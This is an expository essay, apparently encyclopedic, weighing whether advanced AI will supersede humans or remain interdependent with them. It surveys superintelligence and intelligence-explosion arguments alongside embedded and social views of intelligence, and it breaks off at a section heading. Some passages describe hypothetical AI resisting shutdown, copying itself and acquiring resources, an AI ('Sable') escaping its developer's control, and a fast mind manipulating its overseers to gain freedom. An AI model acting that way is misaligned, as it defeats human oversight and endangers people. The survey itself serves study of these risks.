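# Will advanced AI supersede humans as an autonomous intelligence, or remain interdependent with them?

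## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether advanced AI will supersede humans or remain interdependent with them. Both sides expect machines to become much more capable than they are now. Some expect an autonomous intelligence that surpasses human ability and then no longer needs people. Others hold that intelligence, including human intelligence, always depends on a social and physical setting, and they expect human and machine intelligence to develop together.

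An AI company in 2026 has models, many copies of those models running at once, employees, chips, and power stations somewhere behind the chips. The dispute is about which of these the word "intelligence" covers, and which of them will stay necessary. A demonstration that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in April 2026 makes the difficulty concrete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for roughly $18,000 of computing, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. (If the two kept ordinary hours, the agents spent about ten times as long on it.)

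One can credit that result to the model, to the nine copies and their forum, or to a larger system that includes the staff who chose the problem and the machines that ran the work. The same choice arises with Anthropic's figures on its own programming. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's products, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers still ship the code, although one of them had written none himself for about five months.

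### Surpassing, autonomy and supersession

Arguments about the future of AI often conflate three claims. The first is that AI surpasses humans, meaning that it does better than they do at one or more tasks. The second is that AI is autonomous, which can mean that it acts without human direction or that it maintains itself without human help. A program that runs for months without instructions, in a building that people power and repair, is autonomous only in the first sense. The third is that AI supersedes humans, meaning that they no longer affect or contribute to what happens because AI does what they did.

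OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy with surpassing humans, as if a system that had one would have the other. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) survey definitions of AGI, including the charter's, and find no agreed one. They trace the disagreement to conflicting values. For instance, someone who defines AGI by paid work has already decided that other work counts for less.

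Chess shows that AI can surpass humans without being broadly autonomous or superseding them. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi. Such a program picks its own moves within a game, which is a very limited form of autonomy, but it does not decide to enter a match or keep its own hardware running. People still play the game, hold tournaments and decide what the programs are for, so the programs have not superseded humans even in chess.

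A system can also be autonomous without surpassing humans. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A system that can only call a calculator may run calculations all day unattended, while a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every action. The paper sorts systems into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, it varies only the design and keeps the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research while the system suggests search queries and completes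 code. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan with the system, and the two divide the work. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and direction when the system asks, and the system plans and carries out the research.

Somebody grants this kind of autonomy to a system, and it concerns only how the system is directed, not whether it could keep itself running. Measurement also lags behind the concept. *Levels of Autonomy* calls for separate tests of autonomy and capability, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system can work unsupervised. The compendium also repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

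AI might supersede humans in making decisions without any one machine being exceptionally intelligent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the main systems of society through many small shifts, with no single transformative advance in what AI can do. It describes this as a risk that people can still avoid with enough effort.

### Superintelligence

An intellect that far surpasses human intelligence is usually called a superintelligence, a term whose standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), describes an intellect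 that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue and AlphaZero do not meet this definition. Erler and Müller class them as narrow superintelligences, which vastly outdo humans in one domain but cannot work outside it.

Both times, Bostrom did not specify how the intellect would be built. In 1998 he said it could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers, or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

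The 2014 book gives more scope for counting groups as superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when somebody adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all. The summary adds that companies and governments act slowly compared with their own members, which is close to Bostrom's old reason for leaving them out. That reason less clearly excludes a company staffed by fast copies of one AI model, because one could probably hold a conversation with such a company.

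So a person can accept Bostrom's definition and expect either one mind or many. The definition also covers only performance. An intellect could meet it while people still ran the power station. A further argument is needed to show that an AI that surpassed humans would also become autonomous or supersede them. The best-known candidate is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, and machine ability grows rapidly as a result.

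### How developers train and run current systems

Most of the systems in this dispute are built around a large language model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to calculate probabilities for what comes next in a text. Developers produce the model in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developers collect a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn much of what the writing is about. Evans, Bratton and Agüera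 y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accordingly describe each parameter as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange".

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and typically a second model learns to predict their preferences and scores the attempts. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can provide the score by testing whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. People then supply the problems and the checks, and the model finds its own methods of solving the problems. Judging whether AI will keep needing human knowledge requires looking at both stages, because pretraining draws on that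 knowledge far more heavily than an automatic check does.

A finished model is a file, so a company can run thousands of copies of it at once on different chips. By itself, each copy only produces text. Developers can make it part of an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, if they connect it to software that can act, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. At each step, the harness assembles the text the model will read, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and feeds back the result. It may also store notes when the record grows too long, or launch several attempts and keep the best. A model that does well in a good harness can do badly in a poor one, so a test result measures the model and harness together. In Anthropic's demonstration,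 nine copies shared their findings through a common forum, which was also separate from the model.

### Partnership as a research programme

The idea that people and computers would think best together is older than any of these systems. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the only species of insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. This is interdependence in a strict sense, because each side needs something the other supplies.

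Licklider, a psychologist by training, proposed that people would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. In one case he took several hours to put six experiments into comparable form and a few seconds to see what they showed. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

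In some large information and control systems of his day, he noted, the operators mainly performed functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He did not consider these systems symbiotic, because they were attempts at full automation that had fallen short. Similarly, the fact that an AI company still employs people does not show that its AI and its people are interdependent in the way the fig tree and its pollinator are. The people may only be doing work that the next model will automate.

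Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered unique to it. He conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone, partly, he said, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, but he expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. The fifteen, he added, might be 10 or 500. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". His case for partnership is therefore compatible with the view that AI will eventually supersede humans.

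Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, asked where the intelligence in such a partnership is, a question Licklider had mostly left alone. Engelbart, an engineer at the Californian research institute SRI, wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He argued that this meant improving a whole system made up of a person, their language, artifacts and methods, and the training to use them. He also looked for the source of intelligence inside a computer doing a complicated job. A programmer can break the overall process down into the statements of a programming language and then basic machine commands, hardware designers can continue through registers and logic circuits to transistors, and physicists can go further still. No single layer holds the intelligence, which is "elusively distributed throughout a hierarchy of functional processes".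 If it depends on any one thing, he concluded, it is organisation. He thought the same was true of a human being and the nerve cells of the brain.

Engelbart therefore concludes that when a person works with good tools, the amplified intelligence belongs to the system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. Applied to the AI company, this would make "intelligence" a word for the whole arrangement of models, copies, staff and machines. But if intelligence comes from organisation, the organised parts need not include a human. People designed many of the layers in Engelbart's own example, but none of those layers contains a person.

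### Three views and where they part

The successor view is that advanced AI will be an autonomous intelligence that surpasses humans and can do without them. The embedded view, which Evans and colleagues defend, is that intelligence depends on a social and physical setting, so human and machine intelligence will remain interdependent. The many-systems view falls between these two and holds that AI will surpass humans as a population of systems rather than as a single successor mind.

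They part on five points:

1. Whether a machine can surpass humans in general, or only at particular problems.
2. Whether AI will continue to need knowledge that humans make, once it has learned from what they have already written.
3. Whether there is a single point at which AI overtakes humans, or many separate ones spread over years and kinds of work.
4. Whether humans still add anything once machines perform better. The test cases are human-AI combinations, also called centaurs, in which a person and an AI system work on one task.
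5. When, if ever, AI systems could maintain themselves without humans. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for a population of AI systems that, with its machines, could survive and grow indefinitely with no people at all, a prospect on which the novelist Samuel Butler was already speculating in 1863.

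## The case for an autonomous intelligence that surpasses humans

The successor view rests on a short argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

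### Good's premises

The argument requires someone to build the first machine, and Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. Barrat quotes part of his reasoning in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But if people could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though the factor of two is a guess.

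The next premise, that design is an intellectual activity, is too weak for the argument, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the missing step. If people designed the machine, and the machine is better than people at designing machines, then it can design something better than the best machine people can design, and therefore something better than itself.

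That step depends largely on whether "people" means individuals or groups. Good compared his machine with any one man, but the people who build AI systems work in large groups and use one another's results. A machine could outdo each member of a laboratory and still design worse AI systems than the laboratory as a whole. One answer would be to run many copies of the machine as a laboratory of their own.

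Good also wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In biographical notes from 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over. He changed his mind about the outcome but could keep the idea of the explosion, because the argument for it concerns only what the machine can do.

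### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

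He expected progress to speed up enormously afterwards. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He argued that a mind that could do this much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. The analogy makes a large change plausible but doesn't show how fast it would happen.

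The interface route, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, builds on the programme of Licklider and Engelbart but aims at superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought it was probably an easier way to get there than AI alone, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed that chess tournaments admit human-computer teams, and that designers of decision-support software let users guide the program as much as it informed them.

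The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors" by amplifying their own intelligence. He had hoped this route would also prove clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but concluded that he could not promise it. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and humans evolved through deadly competition, which may have left them with tendencies that a mind built from scratch would lack. The people who took this route also might not stay recognisable, since he expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves.

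Vinge therefore only partly held the successor view. He expected intelligence to far surpass the present human level, and he doubted that anyone could prevent this. He argued that automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that banned it would merely ensure that someone else developed it first.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers, a philosopher, turned Good's reasoning into a list of premises so that critics could see exactly what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

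1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

In this argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The argument defines intelligence by behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the machine is conscious.

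He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. Even so, in 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within the next three decades.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because, as he notes, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. He thought machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning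 algorithm and extend the learning.

Today's language models come from machine learning, which supports the premise that the method behind AI can be extended past human level. However, pretraining aims to predict human writing ever better, and it is not obvious that this leads beyond what the best human writers know. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has no such built-in limit, at least where a check exists. Whether machine learning extends past human level therefore depends partly on how long AI will need human knowledge.

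The crucial assumption behind the third premise is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Let *δ* be the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to that of its creator. If each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, then after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least *δ*ⁿ. With a gain of 10% per generation (*δ* = 1.1), a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

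An intelligence explosion and a modest improvement thus both begin with the same 10%. To support the thesis, Chalmers observes that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. He suggests that Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. The example is weak because Turing designed his wartime machines with colleagues, including Good, who contributed to the theory of the later ones. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumption of sustained, accelerating growth.

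Chalmers says the argument does not depend on there being a single thing called intelligence, which a critic might dispute. It requires, first, some capacity that amplifies itself, as programming ability would if better programmers could write programs that program even better than they do. Second, that capacity must go along with others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's code is relevant to the first condition, but it does not show that each gain in ability produces an equal or larger one. The second condition is a separate empirical question, and Chalmers expects it to hold better for science than for happiness.

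Chalmers considers the defeaters a more serious obstacle than limits on intelligence. War, an accident or a shortage of energy or money could stop the process. He thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. People may not want to build AI+, governments may prevent it, or AI+ systems may not be inclined to create successors. When he raised the possibility of prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

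### From surpassing humans to superseding them

Chalmers lists four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: they die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He prefers the last, as Vinge did. But he expects biological tissue to limit the speed of any enhanced brain, so people who want to keep up will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Vinge's partnership between people and computers would then be a stage in the move to fully non-biological minds.

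Copying and speed are the first reasons to expect AI to do more than outrank humans. A model that could do a researcher's work could be copied to create a whole research staff. Chalmers notes that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was already discussing a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers. To illustrate speed, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of thinking for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge argues that, given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

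Vinge thought speed was the lesser advantage, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow, or the construction of a factory.

A fast and numerous AI might still do only what people ask, so the argument also depends on the AI's goals. Chalmers contrasts the positions of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's, a system with any level of intelligence could have any values, an idea AI researchers call the orthogonality thesis. On Kant's, a fully rational being would also be moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it. Chalmers leans towards Hume's position but is not certain, and the successor view is also closer to Hume's.

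Even if an AI could have any goal, the theory of instrumental goals predicts some of its behaviour. Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so systems with very different final goals should all try to stay running and gain resources. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes and disputes a 2008 statement of the idea by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He wrote that, without special precautions, such a system will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The paper objects that he expects this of every AI, however well designed. The objection is not quite fair, since Omohundro was describing systems built without special precautions, but it does identify a question his argument leaves open, which is how good those precautions could be.

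On this argument, an AI could destroy humans without hating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes people apart because it can use their atoms. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise attributed the danger to competition for the scarce resources that people need to survive. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to say which of Yudkowsky's premises he denied, Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs are not automatically nice. This alone would not make them dangerous. They would also have to pursue a goal persistently across many situations, and Chalmers admits that describing future machines as having goals at all may be a kind of anthropomorphism.

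Other AIs might be able to stop a dangerous AI. Bostrom's 2014 book addresses this possibility with the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains such a lead depends on how long the intelligence explosion takes compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. If a project is six months ahead and its system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, it will get there before any rival has a comparable system. If that process takes ten years, rivals will be going through it too, half a year behind. Chalmers similarly suggests that an AI+ that wants to create greater successors may be obstructed by other AI+ systems unless it is the first.

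However, the successor could be many programs rather than one. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) treats a hundred agents as equivalent to a single agency if, from the outside, they behave in one coherent, goal-directed way. A defender of the many-systems view has to deny that the agents would behave this way.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares combine these steps in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human will die.

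Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way developers train models. Developers select for good behaviour and do not write goals into the model, and nobody can read in its parameters what it will pursue once it is far more capable. Many different internal drives would have produced the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sweetness and later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence would similarly end up with preferences nobody intended, and that hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world with living, free people in it.

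Yudkowsky and Soares also think such an AI would win any conflict with humans, just as someone playing a far stronger chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Their book illustrates this with a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control. At first Sable needs people to run power stations and factories, and it disposes of them only when it has machines to do that work. Yudkowsky and Soares thus treat dependence on humans as a temporary inconvenience for the AI. A story can show that this is conceivable, but how long the AI would need people depends on how soon robots could run the mines and chip factories.

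In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) objected that the case depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to establish. If ability grows gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Max Harms, also of MIRI, replied on his colleagues' behalf that the argument does not require a sudden jump. Even if growth is slow, he argued, some system will be the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and tests on weaker systems cannot fully show how it will behave. This is still a reason to worry, but it is compatible with much of Collier's point. The more closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one, the more developers can learn from it about how the dangerous one will behave, and the harder it is to justify the certainty in the book's title.

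### Ability, goals and independence from people

Good's premises and nearly all of Chalmers's are about a system's ability. The arguments about instrumental goals are about what the system would do with that ability. Writers on the successor view have often left a third group of premises implicit, about whether the system could manage without people.

| Step in the argument | What it concerns | Later dispute that attacks it |
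|---|---|---|
| Machines come to outdo people at all intellectual work, including design | Ability | Whether a machine can surpass humans in general |
| The method that reaches human level also leads beyond it | Ability | Whether AI continues to need knowledge that humans make |
| Gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability | Ability | Whether there is a single point of overtaking |
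| One system or project gets decisively ahead of all others | Ability compared with rivals | Whether there is a single point of overtaking |
| The system pursues goals that conflict with human survival or control | Goals | None of the five directly |
| People add nothing to what the machines achieve alone | Independence | Whether humans still add anything once machines perform better |
| AI systems can power, repair and replace their own hardware | Independence | When AI systems could maintain themselves |

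The step about goals matters for whether supersession would be catastrophic, benign or something in between, but not for whether it is possible. Even a perfectly obedient AI could do everything that people now do, leaving them nothing to contribute except orders.

The successor view also does not depend on every step. The small shifts that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would require neither an intelligence explosion nor a single winner. The view is harder to sustain if AI still depends on human labour. An AI that had surpassed every human and outmanoeuvred every rival would still have strong reasons to keep people alive and at work if only they could run the factories that made its chips.

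## The case that intelligence depends on society and surroundings

People who hold the embedded view think Good was wrong to compare a machine with any single person, because even a very clever person can work out little without language, tools, teachers and colleagues.

The view combines three claims that need different evidence: that tools and other people are part of thinking, that people become intelligent through culture, and that earlier leaps in intelligence were new forms of social organisation. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

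### Notebooks and navigators

Andy Clark and his fellow philosopher David Chalmers, who later reconstructed Good's argument, argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside a head should also count when it happens outside one. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he learns, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

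They count an object as part of someone's mind only if it is as available and trusted as Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, finds things in easily, and trusts without checking. An AI model whose answers the user has to double-check would fail this test, while a map app that someone follows without thinking might pass.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can affect thinking, even constantly, without being part of it. The embedded view can still be true if they are right, because Otto will not find the museum if he loses his notebook, whether the notebook is part of his mind or only a tool his mind depends on.

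In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on either side of the bridge sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, which a sailor could help to find by reading a bearing without knowing it himself. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) summarises the study as showing that navigation emerged from coordinated steps across charts, instruments, spoken reports and mental arithmetic, and that no crew member had all the knowledge it required.

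Once, the gyrocompass, which gives directions relative to true north, failed while the ship was entering harbour. The team had to work out each true bearing by adding four numbers: the bearing relative to the bow, the magnetic compass heading, and corrections for the ship's own magnetism and for the local difference between magnetic and true north. At first they were slow and made mistakes, but over dozens of position lines they settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic among themselves, without anyone planning it.

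This is good evidence that a group can do, and even learn, something that none of its members could do or design alone. It also shows how easily the parts of such a system can change. The gyrocompass had already been sparing the sailors the arithmetic, and a satellite receiver can now find a ship's position without them. Otto's case supports the same conclusion, because Clark and Chalmers judge a component by what it does, not by what it is made of. An AI agent whose harness stores notes between steps is roughly in Otto's position.

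### Growing up in a culture

The second claim is that human minds become intelligent by learning from other people, whereas tools and crews might only help minds that are already intelligent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the process behind this the cultural ratchet. Somebody improves a tool or a practice, others copy it accurately enough to preserve the improvement, and somebody later improves it again. Tomasello argued that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have a normal human brain but very little of what people call human intelligence.

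Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested a related idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of problem. If humans are specialists in learning from others, children who have had no schooling should do better mainly on social problems. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. In the physical tests, they had to find hidden rewards, compare quantities and understand how tools work. In the social tests, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, communicate by gesture and work out what somebody was trying to do.

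| Group | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and about twice as well on social ones. The statistician Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, cites the experiment to support the claim that humans have probably evolved to absorb traditions by immersion and practice.

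A known weakness of the comparison is that humans ran the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with another. This may have lowered the apes' social scores in particular. Older children and adults do far better than chimpanzees on physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute that later lead to what children learn from others, but an experiment on toddlers can't show this.

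The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population that learns from itself in this way, and he argues that its size matters. In a model from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), *N* learners each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*, and luck and experiment scatter the copies with a spread *β*, so that a few turn out better than the original. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

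Δ*z* = *β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

Skill grows only if the group is large enough. The threshold is about 600 learners if *α* is seven times *β*, and about 4,500 if it is nine times *β*. Below the threshold, people lose skills even though they are no less clever than before. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later seem to have given up bone tools and fishing. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the archaeological evidence and the assumption that people copy the best performer in the whole group.

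Henrich's equation, even if correct, does not require the learners to be human. A developer can copy a model's parameters exactly, which makes *α* zero for everything stored in them, so that skill never declines at any population size. But copies of one model may also make similar attempts, which makes *β* small. A thousand copies could then discover less than a thousand people would, so on this account the similarity of the machines would limit their society more than the absence of humans would.

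### The Sumerian scribe

Evans and colleagues extend the argument to the whole history of intelligence, arguing that each earlier "intelligence explosion" was the appearance of a new social unit of thought rather than an upgrade to individual brains. On their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy later moved social intelligence into institutions that could coordinate people over longer periods than any one member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

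The scribe resembles Hutchins's sailor, except that the system outlives the scribe. The grain accounts, like companies, would not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, because there is too much they cannot do. Evans and colleagues do not see this as a defect, because they deny that intelligence is a single quantity that is simply above or below the human level.

The primate example fits their pattern badly, because it concerns an upgrade to the individual. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. The evidence for it is also disputed. *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet, not sociality, predicted brain size. Language, writing and bureaucracy are stronger examples, because human brains changed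 little while people's collective abilities changed enormously.

Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in this sequence because developers train models on the record of human communication, which transfers social intelligence into the machine in an external form. They cite experiments in which reasoning models seemed to hold debates within their own output, and they conclude that people will get more powerful AI by composing richer social systems, not by building one enormous oracle. We can't infer from the earlier steps whether those systems will need people, because humans took part in every step when there was nobody else to do so.

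### Large models as a kind of market

An earlier article that Evans co-wrote, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), applied this way of thinking to the models themselves. It argues that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. Like writing, print and internet search, a model gives people access to information that other people have produced, and it also reorganises that information on a large scale, as markets and bureaucracies do.

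People can make and buy a product while knowing very little about what went into it, because the price compresses those details into one number. Nobody can recover the details from that number. An election result compresses millions of opinions in a similar way, and a large model compresses text and pictures. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

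The comparison changes what it would mean for AI to surpass or supersede humans. Markets surpassed individual humans long ago at coordinating production, but few people would describe this as humans losing to a rival intelligence. A market also cannot supersede its traders, because it has no prices without them. If a large model is the same kind of thing, the idea of a model that no longer needs people makes no sense either.

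Shalizi, another of the four, writes more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in shared signs, rules and habits. For example, inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks large models offer stored intellect but no creative intelligence.

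Farrell and Shalizi develop the social half of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Their main concept is coarse-graining, which means replacing something complex with a simplified description that people can work with. Such descriptions benefit some people and harm others. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with worse until the mixture barely qualified for a better price, at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to fight a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI is doing to them.

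### Models that act

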